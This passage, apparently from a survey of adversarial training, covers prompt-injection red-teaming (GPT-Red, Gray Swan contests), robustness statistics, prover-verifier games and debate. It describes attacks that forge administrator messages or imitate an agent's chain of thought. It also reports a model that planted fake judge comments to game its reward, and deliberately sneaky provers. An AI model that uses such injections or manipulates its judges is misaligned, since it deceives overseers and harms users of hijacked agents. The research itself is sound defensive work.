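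The judges remain a weak point. In some settings, a developer's rule bans emojis and other symbols, and a program checks the defender's reply for them. Attackers learned to ask for a reply in Chinese, which fails the check even though the developer would not object to it. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers commonly exploit such ambiguous cases. For jailbreaks, the researchers reject attacks that already contain the harmful material and ask only for a translation or similar rewording, since the reply would tell the user nothing new.

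### One defender or many

In GPT-Red's early experiments, which used only one defender, the attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding defenders with different strengths mostly fixed this.

Suppose there are three defenders and three tricks, and each trick works 90% of the time on one defender and 10% of the time on the other two. An attacker that faces only the first defender can use the first trick every time and succeed 90% of the time. If it faces all three defenders equally often, the same trick succeeds only about 37% of the time, the average of 90%, 10% and 10%. An attacker that first probes the defender and then picks the right trick succeeds 90% of the time again. Reinforcement learning will therefore favour probing, as long as no single trick works on every defender. This is why Wallace and colleagues stress including defenders that are highly robust to different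 types of attack.

Wallace and colleagues tested the idea with an early attacker trained against nine fixed defenders. Attacks that worked on one defender often failed on the other eight, which suggests that the attacker was tailoring them. This is good evidence that it had more than one attack, but it doesn't show how many techniques there were. They otherwise base their claim of strong diversity on reading the attacks, and nobody has published a measurement of GPT-Red's techniques like the one in PIPETTE. Also, the defenders in the final run were OpenAI's past models, which may share weaknesses that none of them would expose.

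Letting the defender learn seems to help as well. In smaller experiments on direct prompt injection, attackers trained against a fixed defender became good at beating it, but did worse against others and were more prone to collapse. In self-play, the attacker's success rate dropped each time the defender learned to resist a trick, then recovered as the attacker found another. Later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones against every version of the defender. This suggests the two players weren't just cycling through the same strategies, since a late attacker should then have lost to some early defenders.

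The same experiments compared defenders trained against three kinds of attacker: a fixed prompted model, the same model that could also test drafts, and a self-play attacker. Training against the self-play attacker produced the fastest gains and the most robust defender on held-out tests. This comparison is the most direct evidence that training the attacker, and not just having one, improves the defender, although it covers only one smaller GPT-5 model and only direct injections.

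### How good an attacker GPT-Red became

On tasks from a public injection competition, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%. This lead seems to come partly from being able to query the defender and partly from training. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and did much better when it could query the defender. GPT-Red, which had trained with these queries, did better still. Wallace and colleagues add that humans might still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

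Two other trials used systems unlike those in training. In one, GPT-Red faced an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red faked a message from a trusted administrator and got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order. In the other trial, GPT-Red and a GPT-5.5 that had not been trained as an attacker each tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios. They progressed at about the same rate on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red continued to have new successes.

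GPT-Red also found a class of attack that was new to OpenAI, in which the planted text imitates the defender's chain of thought. The defender then mistakes the attacker's instructions for conclusions it has already reached. These attacks appeared only late in training, after simpler ones had stopped working. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from its products so that the attack skills GPT-Red learned don't become available to real attackers.

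### The hardening of GPT-5.6

OpenAI next used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of these imitation chains of thought in a test, while GPT-5.1 had resisted 5.2%. GPT-Red could test and revise its attacks in a repeat of the competition scenarios, but fewer than 4% of its attempts on GPT-5.6 succeeded. By the team's count, which corrected one grading error, GPT-5.6 also resisted every human-written attack from the competition.

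GPT-5.6 scored lower on harder tests. Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also excluded from training one dataset in each area, such as web search, and the entire area of agentic coding. Across these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. The scores are lower partly because some tests contain only strong attacks, and partly because grading errors make a perfect score impossible on some tests. They are still more informative about how the model copes with something it hasn't trained on.

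The attacker's success rate also depends heavily on the type of injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, in about 0.05% of attempts, and its indirect injections in 3.77%. The two smaller models resisted indirect injections slightly better, with attack success rates of 3.32% and 2.94%. An agent often can't reject a document that contains an injection, because it needs the rest for its task.

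In their announcement, Wallace and colleagues say they tested for over-refusal and found ordinary capabilities unaffected. They conclude that the gains came from better resistance to attacks.

### How far the results reach

It is hard to say how much of the improvement GPT-Red caused, because GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 are several releases apart and differ in much more than this training. Comparing GPT-5.6 with an intermediate model wouldn't isolate GPT-Red's effect either, since OpenAI had used weaker predecessors of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or GPT-5.3, according to the announcement. Comparing two versions of GPT-5.6, one trained without these attacks, would show the effect, but Wallace and colleagues report no such experiment.

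The results also provide less evidence about self-play than they may seem to. GPT-Red had trained through self-play against other defenders, and that training was over when it wrote the attacks for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 therefore learned from a strong attacker that did not adapt to it.

This also means the defender was trained last. GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 then trained on GPT-Red's attacks. In Go, defenders in the same position looked safe until someone trained a new attacker against them. GPT-Red can adjust its attacks during an exercise, which makes the test harder than replaying old attacks, but Wallace and colleagues do not report training an attacker specifically against the finished GPT-5.6. OpenAI plans to train stronger attackers against its newer models, which would provide that test.

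GPT-Red's coverage is also limited, as Wallace and colleagues say it had less training on images, attacks spread over several turns and jailbreaks. The next month, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported that an updated ChatGPT model's resistance to multi-turn jailbreaks was only comparable to that of recent predecessors. This is consistent with the gap in training, but it is weak evidence because OpenAI ran the test at the model's lowest reasoning setting and called the results directional. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also mentions a separate automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. The search used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip.

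OpenAI scaled up the GPT-Red approach for its next model, Astra, which resisted both indirect injections and multi-turn jailbreaks better than its predecessor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which cuts the failure rate from 3.77% to 0.21%. The jailbreak improvement was measured against attackers that OpenAI had kept out of training and that differed considerably from the ones used in training. It is stronger evidence that robustness carries over to unfamiliar attackers, because the injection score comes from the same GPT-Red tests that OpenAI introduced with the previous model.

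A persistent attacker can still succeed when the failure rate is low. If every attempt had an independent 3.77% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be about 54%. At 0.21%, it would be about 4%. Real attempts aren't independent, since some tasks are much easier to attack than others, but attackers can choose the easier ones.

The programmer Willison makes a similar point about an email agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which withstood 6,000 injection attempts. He thinks the laboratories' training has made injections much harder, but he still advises against deploying an agent where one successful injection could do irreversible damage. The attempts included only the attacks those people thought of, so the result doesn't limit how often someone with a better method would succeed. If they had been a random sample of all possible attacks, 6,000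 failures would put the true success rate below about 0.05% with 95% confidence.

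## How robustness is measured and what it means for automation

Someone who wants to leave an agent unattended needs to know how often it will fail in use. Developers can only estimate this from tests, and the estimate depends heavily on who chooses the attacks.

### Fixed and adaptive tests

The easiest test to run replays previously collected attacks. It is repeatable and gives every model the same attacks. But these attacks worked on earlier models, and developers may since have trained on them or on similar ones. Wallace and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that OpenAI's latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, though GPT-5.6 resisted only just over half of the attacks in the hardest of their own tests.

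Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how well attacks transfer between models by replaying the attacks from 62 successful battles among Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacks succeeded in 67.2% of trials against the model they had originally beaten, but in only 11.8% against the other two. A developer who tested a model only with attacks written for its competitors would greatly overestimate its robustness.

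Jain and colleagues' main experiment used adaptive attackers, which read each reply from the model being tested before trying again. The attacking model had up to 15 attempts to manipulate the other in each of 21 scenarios. In one scenario, the attacker had to get an agent that screens research papers to accept a paper it should have rejected. On the first attempt, attackers won no battles against Opus or GPT-5.4 and 1.0% against Gemini. Within 15 attempts, they won 7.9% against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini, and the rates were still rising when the battles ended.

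An attacker with fifteen attempts would win more often than one with a single attempt, even without any learning. But in a follow-up on three scenarios, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 battles, while attackers with the same number of attempts but no such record won none of 36.

Real attackers can also learn from replies, so the adaptive test is fairer. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) similarly argues in its post *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that attackers keep looking for new methods and tailor them to particular targets and defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that most of the published defences they examined failed against adaptive attackers, as KataGo's defences did.

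The agents that He and colleagues hardened with PIPETTE also did better on fixed tests. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that ready-made injections succeeded in under 0.5% of attempts on average against the two small models. Adaptive attackers hijacked the agents in up to 10% of the 40 test cases, although part of that gap arises because those cases were chosen for being especially vulnerable.

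A test can also give credit to the wrong part of a system. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *ACEA*, describe a run of thirty attacks in which a deliberately minimal filter got a perfect score without blocking anything, because the model behind it declined all thirty. The same filter would have given a weaker model no protection.

### An attempt to rule out failures

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix et al., 2022) describes how the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tried to train a classifier that would never miss a certain kind of failure. In a simple task, a language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, and the classifier had to reject any continuation in which a character was injured.

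The classifier went through three rounds of attacks and was retrained on the results each time. In the first round, contractors wrote examples by hand that the classifier wrongly passed as safe. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those examples. In the third, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower that score. The tool computed each word's influence from gradients, much as a saliency map does.

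After adversarial training of the classifier, contractors using the tool took an average of 26 minutes to find a failure, up from 13. Without the tool, they took 44 minutes, up from 20. The remaining failures also seemed milder, with more implied injuries and fewer explicit ones, although this rests on one researcher's ratings of ten examples per classifier. The researchers could still find cases of direct injury when they attacked the classifier themselves. Roughly doubling the time needed to find a failure is an improvement, but it is still far from the goal of no failures.

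The improvement from adversarial training did not show up in an ordinary test on random samples. Of about 100,000 new story excerpts, 2,447 contained an injury, and the classifier let two of these through both before and after the training. That is a rate of 0.08%, but with so few misses the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%. Random sampling is a poor way to compare very reliable systems, so Ziegler and colleagues also measured how long people needed to find a failure.

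The low failure rate depended on a strict setting that rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations. This hardly affected the quality of the stories, because the system could discard a sentence and write another. An equally strict setting would hurt performance more for an agent with only one right way to finish its task.

### Public contests

In contests, many people attack the same models. The largest source of data on indirect prompt injection is a contest that the security company Gray Swan ran in late 2025 with AI companies and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. An attack generally succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and its final reply to the user showed no sign of it.

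The table compares it with two other contests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the first, an earlier Gray Swan contest. Jain and colleagues ran the second in March and April 2026. Teams in that contest submitted programs that attacked or defended automatically, all built on the same small open model.

| Contest | Participants | Attacks | Successes | Attack success rate |
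|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, 22 models | Almost 2,000 people | About 1.8 million attempts | Over 62,000 | About 3.4% of attempts |
| Dziemian and colleagues, 13 models | 464 people | 271,588 attempts | 8,648 | 3.2% of attempts |
| Jain and colleagues, one model | 21 attacking and 20 defending programs | 17,584 battles of up to ten attempts | 3,439 | 19.6% of battles |

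In the contest on indirect injection, success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus looks much less secure when successes are counted by scenario, since participants beat it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios and beat Gemini in all 37. Successes against every model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so the participants showed no sign of running out of ideas. Their most successful strategy was to plant text that imitates the agent's own reasoning, the same class of attack that OpenAI later reported from GPT-Red.

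Dziemian and colleagues also replayed a selection of the successful attacks against every model. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models. None of the replayed attacks that had worked on the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. A fixed test built from the failures of weak models may therefore reveal very little about how robust a strong model is.

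These percentages don't directly measure risk in ordinary use. The participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, and the organisers asked companies to switch off their extra filters. But attackers could not build up an attack over several turns, and the averages include beginners' attempts. A few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results, and their success rates were presumably higher than average.

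The models in that contest are now about a year old. Gray Swan held further rounds through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) note that under 1% of attacks carried over from these contests now succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Kahn (2026) describes a larger contest that Gray Swan opened in October with $300,000 in prizes. It targets agents as companies deploy them, so its results should be a better guide to current products.

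Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents takes much more technical skill than attacking chatbots did, and that fewer people are able and willing to do it. Falling success rates could therefore partly reflect a shortage of good attackers.

### A small chance, many times over

As with GPT-Red's injections, a low success rate per attempt can still give a persistent attacker good odds. Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on Gray Swan's contests, gives a rate of one violation in every 25 chats, or 4%. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is

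1 − 0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 0.87

or 87%.

How much repeated attempts help an attacker depends on whether the attempts are independent. Suppose an attacker succeeds 40% of the time on one task in ten and never on the others. The average success rate is 4%, but 50 attempts at each task will succeed on only the one vulnerable task in ten. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from a Gray Swan benchmark that fall between this case and full independence. Strong attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%.

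However, an attacker who learns from earlier attempts can succeed more often than the first-attempt success rate would predict. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, first attempts almost never worked, so extrapolating from them would have predicted almost no successes against Opus or GPT-5.4. Developers therefore need to measure attack success over as many attempts as they expect a real attacker to make.

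### What a clean test record proves

Now suppose an agent has survived every attack in a test. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 3,000 trials and a failure rate of 0.1%, this is

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If a system completes 3,000 trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. In general, when no failures occur, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials.

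This limit, like the one for the email agent that withstood 6,000 injections, holds only for attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026), hand-written injections failed in all 140 trials against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 working in a web browser. Saban puts the upper limit on the success rate at 2.60%, slightly above the shortcut's 2.1% because he uses a more cautious type of interval. When the same models worked as coding agents, hand-written attacks of another kind succeeded up to 100% of the time, so the browser result, though correct, did not apply to coding.

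Scale is the other difficulty. If an agent takes 100,000 actions a day that expose it to attacks like those in the test, a failure rate of 0.1% means 100 failures a day. The true rate may be much lower, but 3,000 clean trials can't show that. Lowering the upper bound to one failure a day would take about 300,000 clean trials. If each trial were an adaptive attack with 250 runs of the agent, as in He and colleagues' tests, the developer would have to run the agent 75 million times.

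### Whether more computation favours the attacker

A developer might hope to stay ahead by spending more on training than attackers spend on attacks. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested this with language models of up to about 12 billion weights, mostly on simple classification tasks such as recognising spam. The main attack used gradients to choose ten tokens that would make the model misclassify a text when added to it. In each round of adversarial training, the model learned from new attacks as well as old ones. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%.

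Attackers that used more computation still succeeded more often. For a model of any given size, each time the defender doubled its training computation, the attacker needed less than twice as much computation to keep succeeding 2% of the time. If the attacker needed 1.5 times as much each time, after ten doublings the defender would use 1,024 times its original amount and the attacker only about 58 times.

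The attacker's advantage is smaller than it sounds, because the defender trains only once, while the attacker in these experiments had to search again for every text. Larger models also shifted the balance towards the defender. Howe and colleagues suggest that if the trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model will eventually take more compute than defending it, but none of the models they trained reached that point.

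Model size also mattered against an unfamiliar attack that inserted tokens 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end: large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones kept less. When the tokens came at the beginning, adversarial training didn't reliably help models of any size.

Agents with a mailbox differ greatly from spam classifiers, but in 2026 experiments on current agents, Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind also found that every model they tested was much less resistant to more capable attackers.

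### Failures without an attacker

An agent can resist every prompt injection and still do something its user would not want. If asked to free up space in a mailbox, it might delete a signed contract because the attachment is large. Training against prompt injection does not directly teach an agent how far its user's instructions extend. Redwood's classifier is a small example of this limitation. After adversarial training, attackers needed twice as long to beat it, but it missed as many injuries in ordinary stories as before.

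Fortune reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. The cases show that agents can go wrong without an attacker, but they are poor evidence about whether adversarial training helps or harms reliability. Judging that would require knowing which model was involved in each case, how developers had trained it and how many tasks it had completed without trouble.

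Gray Swan plans for such failures even in its contests. Kahn reports that a person must direct every AI agent that takes part, and that the company bars anyone who ignores an agent that goes off course. The company also watches for agents breaking out of the test environment.

### Limits on what an agent can do

Dziemian and colleagues conclude that training the model isn't enough, and call for systems that restrict what an agent can do and stop untrusted text from steering its actions. In the resignation case, the agent needed permission only to read mail and draft an automatic reply. Without permission to send new messages, it could not have sent the letter, however convincing the injection was. The same restriction also guards against the agent's own mistakes, which training it to spot injections would not prevent.

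Permissions can't block a harmful action that looks like part of the job. In one contest scenario, the attacker tried to make an email agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so that the user would miss it. An agent that sorts email needs permission to mark messages as read.

The instructions and software around a model also make a large difference to its robustness. In Jain and colleagues' contest, the attackers' win rate varied by 26.5 percentage points between defending programs that all used the same model. In a separate test, adding one paragraph that told the defender to trust its original task over later additions cut successful attacks from 110 to 70 out of 270. The paragraph stopped all the attacks in two scenarios that relied on forged authority, but had no effect in one where the attacker tried to extract a password.

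A person can approve or refuse actions that can't be undone. This works only if the person sees the action itself before it happens, because the successful attacks in Dziemian and colleagues' contest generally left no trace in the agent's final reply, and the full record of an agent's actions is usually too long for a user to check. Requests for approval also have to be rare. At ten seconds each, checking 100,000 actions a day would take about 278 hours, or 35 people working full time. If only one action in a thousand needed approval, one person could spend several minutes on each of the 100.

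## Training models to give explanations others can check

A person who has to approve an agent's riskiest actions needs reasons they can check in a few minutes. Self-play in Go or in red-teaming doesn't reward models for giving such reasons, so several teams have changed the game to reward a model when its argument convinces a weaker judge, while an opponent tries to convince the same judge of something false. An argument that convinces a hard-to-fool judge should also be easier for people to check, a quality researchers call legibility.

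### A prover and a verifier

In complexity theory, a proof is a message that lets a weak but trusted verifier check a claim made by a powerful but untrusted prover. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) turns this into a game between two neural networks. In one example, the verifier must decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The verifier is rewarded for the right answer, and the prover is rewarded whenever the verifier outputs yes, even when that answer is wrong.

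The two networks learned a procedure in which the prover sends a pair of coordinates and the verifier checks that spot for a plus. If the image has no plus, the prover sends the coordinates of the most convincing patch it can find, and the verifier rejects it. Such a procedure is complete if some prover can always convince the verifier when the answer is yes, and sound if no prover can convince it when the answer is no.

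The order in which the players choose their strategies matters. If the verifier commits first to accepting only coordinates that point to a plus, the prover does best by sending the right ones. If the prover commits first, it does best by sending messages that carry no information, because any pattern in them would help the verifier recognise the images without a plus. When both choose at once, in one Nash equilibrium the verifier ignores the prover and the prover sends nothing useful. Anil and colleagues proved that if the verifier commits first, before it sees the particular image, every equilibrium is complete and sound. They also found that verifiers trained with fully cooperative provers were easy to deceive.

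### Why correct answers became harder to check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the idea to language models from the GPT-4 family solving school mathematics problems. They first trained a model only to reach the correct final answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions got longer, often solving a problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible even when the answer was right.

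They then gave human contractors 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. The contractors judged the original model's solutions reliably, but they became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on. The decline was steepest on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, which is where a check is most useful.

The reward probably explains much of this. It depends only on the final answer, so it encourages a second attempt at the same problem if that makes the answer slightly more reliable, but not steps that only help the reader. The original model had learned from human-written mathematics and wrote in a similar style. Training penalized drifting away from that model, but the penalty was too weak to keep the solutions readable.

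### Helpful and sneaky provers

To keep the solutions checkable, Kirchner and colleagues added a small verifier and gave the prover two roles. The prover should write solutions that the verifier accepts, correct ones in the helpful role and wrong ones in the sneaky role. A single model plays both roles, and the prompt specifies which one.

The verifier trains first in each round, as Anil and colleagues' theory recommends. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds. The prover then trains against this verifier by reinforcement learning. Both models restart from their original weights in every round, and only the verifier's training data changes.

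For each problem, the prover writes a batch of solutions in one role. Let V′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the batch average. The reward is

s · V′ if V′ is above zero, and −1 otherwise

where s is +1 if the answer suits the role (correct for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions that score 3, 1, −1 and −3, which average 0. If the first is correct, it earns 3. If the second is wrong, it loses 1. The last two each lose 1 even if they are correct, because the verifier found them less convincing than average. A prover can therefore lose reward for being right in an unconvincing way, and this pushes it to write for the verifier.

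A more obvious reward gives a fixed penalty to every solution that doesn't suit its role and the verifier's score to every other solution. This worked less well in the experiments. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning much about correctness.

The verifier acts as the judge, and training against the attacks also makes it more robust. To test it, the team trained new sneaky provers that shared no weights with the helpful one, much as others tested KataGo's defences with new attackers. The new provers generally took longer to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. A verifier trained with a hundredth of the computation used for the prover withstood every attack after the first round, although each attacker was trained for only 8,000 steps. A verifier trained with a thousandth of the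 prover's computation remained exploitable until the fifth round.

The method also needs a suitable size gap between the prover and the verifier. With a verifier a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become more robust, and the solutions were again hard to read. The training settings may have been wrong for these sizes, but Kirchner and colleagues also suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it.

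### What legibility cost

The contractors got faster and more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions over successive rounds. By the end, they could check them as well as they could check the original model's, and the new solutions were correct much more often. No people took part in the training, so what the prover learned from being checked by a small model also helped people check its work. In a pilot study with design flaws, the contractors also got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, which had become subtler, such as translating a single sentence into the wrong equation.

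Training for legibility reduced accuracy substantially. Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, while the model trained only for correctness solved about 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. They think their estimate may be too pessimistic, because the same text had to serve as both the model's working and the explanation for the reader.

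Kim and Lee separated these jobs by first training a solver only for correct answers and then freezing it. They trained a second model, the translator, to rewrite the solver's work in a form that a small verifier could check. The translator had to keep the solver's answer, while a sneaky translator produced arguments for wrong answers. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and the translated solutions were right on 56.9%. A prover trained in roughly the original way got only 22.3%.

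The tax disappeared in this test, but the result is weaker evidence about legibility, because Kim and Lee ran no tests with people and report only that the solutions generally became shorter and better structured. Their models were small and old by 2026 standards. They also note that their version of the original game gave the prover no room to reason before writing its proof, which may account for much of its low score.

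### Debate

Prover-verifier games need problems with known answers to determine which solutions the verifier should accept. Debate is an attempt to train models without known answers. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two copies of a model give answers to a question and then take turns arguing before a human judge, who picks the winner. The models learn the game by self-play.

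In an example from Irving and colleagues, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to know about passports beforehand, because each debater has a reason to bring up whatever hurts the other's case. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that experiments have to settle whether this holds in a given setting.

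Their theoretical argument shows how much a limited judge could achieve if both debaters played perfectly. Let H be a judge that can only do quick checks, and q a question. A single model can offer a piece of evidence x for the judge to check. With an opponent, Alice wins if

there is an x such that, for every reply y, H(q, x, y) = yes

More rounds add more layers of "there is" and "for every". If the number of rounds can grow with the size of the question, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

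Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 primes below a million, which is one too many. She must also say how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. The judge checks that these two figures add up to her total. If they do, at least one of them is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then has to split that half the same way. After about 20 splits they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime, instead of testing numbers up to a million.

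In a small experiment, Irving and colleagues had two programs debate which digit an image showed. The judge was a classifier that saw only the pixels the debaters revealed. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% when it saw six pixels.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The original theory assumes perfect play, for which the honest debater might need an impossible amount of computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents forms of debate in which an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation, even if its opponent uses vastly more.

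Another difficulty, the obfuscated-arguments problem, arises when a debater breaks a false claim into many parts and neither side can tell which part is false. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) illustrates it with Beth Barnes's 2020 example of a debate over whether a large number is prime. Alice says it is, but the number is really the product of two large primes. She divides the possible smaller factors into 1,000 ranges and claims that each contains no factor. Exactly 999 of these claims are true. Bob can quickly prove that the number isn't prime, because some tests show this without revealing a factor. But to win the debate he has to name the false claim, and he would have to factor the number to find it or guess with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right.

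The judge could run the quick test too, so this example only illustrates the structure. In a debate about medicine or economics, there may be no such test. Letting Bob win by saying "there must be a mistake somewhere" doesn't help either, because he could say the same about a long, correct argument.

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, still breaks the claim into parts, but Bob, the estimator, now gives the probability that each part is true instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then picks a part and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and they continue with that part. In the example, Bob can give every range a probability of 99.9%. His estimate is off by only a tenth of a percentage point for every range except the one that contains the factor. Alice would have to find that range to show a large error, and she can't find it either.

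The guarantee requires stability, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of an argument's parts must not change the conclusion much. An argument that needs all 1,000 of its steps to be true is not stable. If each step is certain, so is the conclusion, but if each has an independent 99.9% chance of being true, the conclusion holds only about 37% of the time. An honest debater can therefore win only when the correct answer has a stable argument, and nobody knows how many important questions have one. Experiments with language models have so far used much simpler kinds of debate.

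### The first experiments with language models

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on two-choice questions about short science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted, which a program checked against the text. The paper compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

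| Help the judge received | Accuracy of a model as judge | Accuracy of human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Selecting more persuasive arguments made judges more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. The debate result is encouraging because a model trained to win will become more persuasive even if no one intends it. But a judge that hasn't read the story being debated gains a lot just from seeing relevant quotations. A model that could read the whole story scored 92.5% without debate.

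*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) included tasks such as mathematics and logic, where the judge sees everything the debaters see but is less capable. Debate beat consultancy across nine tasks, but consultancy is an easy baseline to beat because the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't read. On the other tasks it helped little or not at all, and it made the strongest judge, which was the same model as the debaters, less accurate.

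They also let the stronger model choose which answer to defend. In consultancy, the judges were just as convinced when it chose wrongly as when it chose rightly. With an opponent present, they caught far more of the wrong choices but also rejected a few more right ones. For training, this may matter more than average accuracy, because a model learns to repeat the mistakes its judge approves.

Neither team trained its models to debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) did so with a small Llama model, again on stories the judge couldn't read. Self-play made the judge 4 percentage points more accurate, although the debaters were rewarded only for winning. After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story. Models trained as consultants seemed to quote less, repeated themselves more and didn't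 make the judge any more accurate.

Most of the benefit came from hearing both sides rather than from the exchange between them. Averaged over the course of training, judges were right 77% of the time with debate and 68% with consultancy. When they read speeches from two consultants who never saw each other's arguments, they were right 75% of the time. Debates with a single round, in which neither debater could respond to the other, worked as well as debates with two. In Irving and colleagues' theory, debate gets its power from many rounds of reply, and this experiment gives little support to that part of the theory.

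### Training by debate on harder problems

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) provides the strongest evidence for debate as a training method. The team trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as judge, and used the correct answers only to measure progress. One copy of the model, the generator, wrote a solution, and another, the critic, argued that it was wrong. If the generator won six of the judge's eight votes, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

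Without a critic, the model learned to manipulate the judge. It inserted comments made to look as if they came from the judge or another player, and after 30% of the training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and its approval kept rising while the model's accuracy fell.

With a critic, the judge stayed about as reliable as it was at the start. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model rewarded for matching the true answers. The two-point gain over training without a critic is modest. The debate-trained model also stayed close to its peak, which is probably more useful because a developer who doesn't know the answers can't tell when to stop training. In preliminary runs, a critic that didn't learn was no better than no critic, which is further evidence that the opponent has to adapt.

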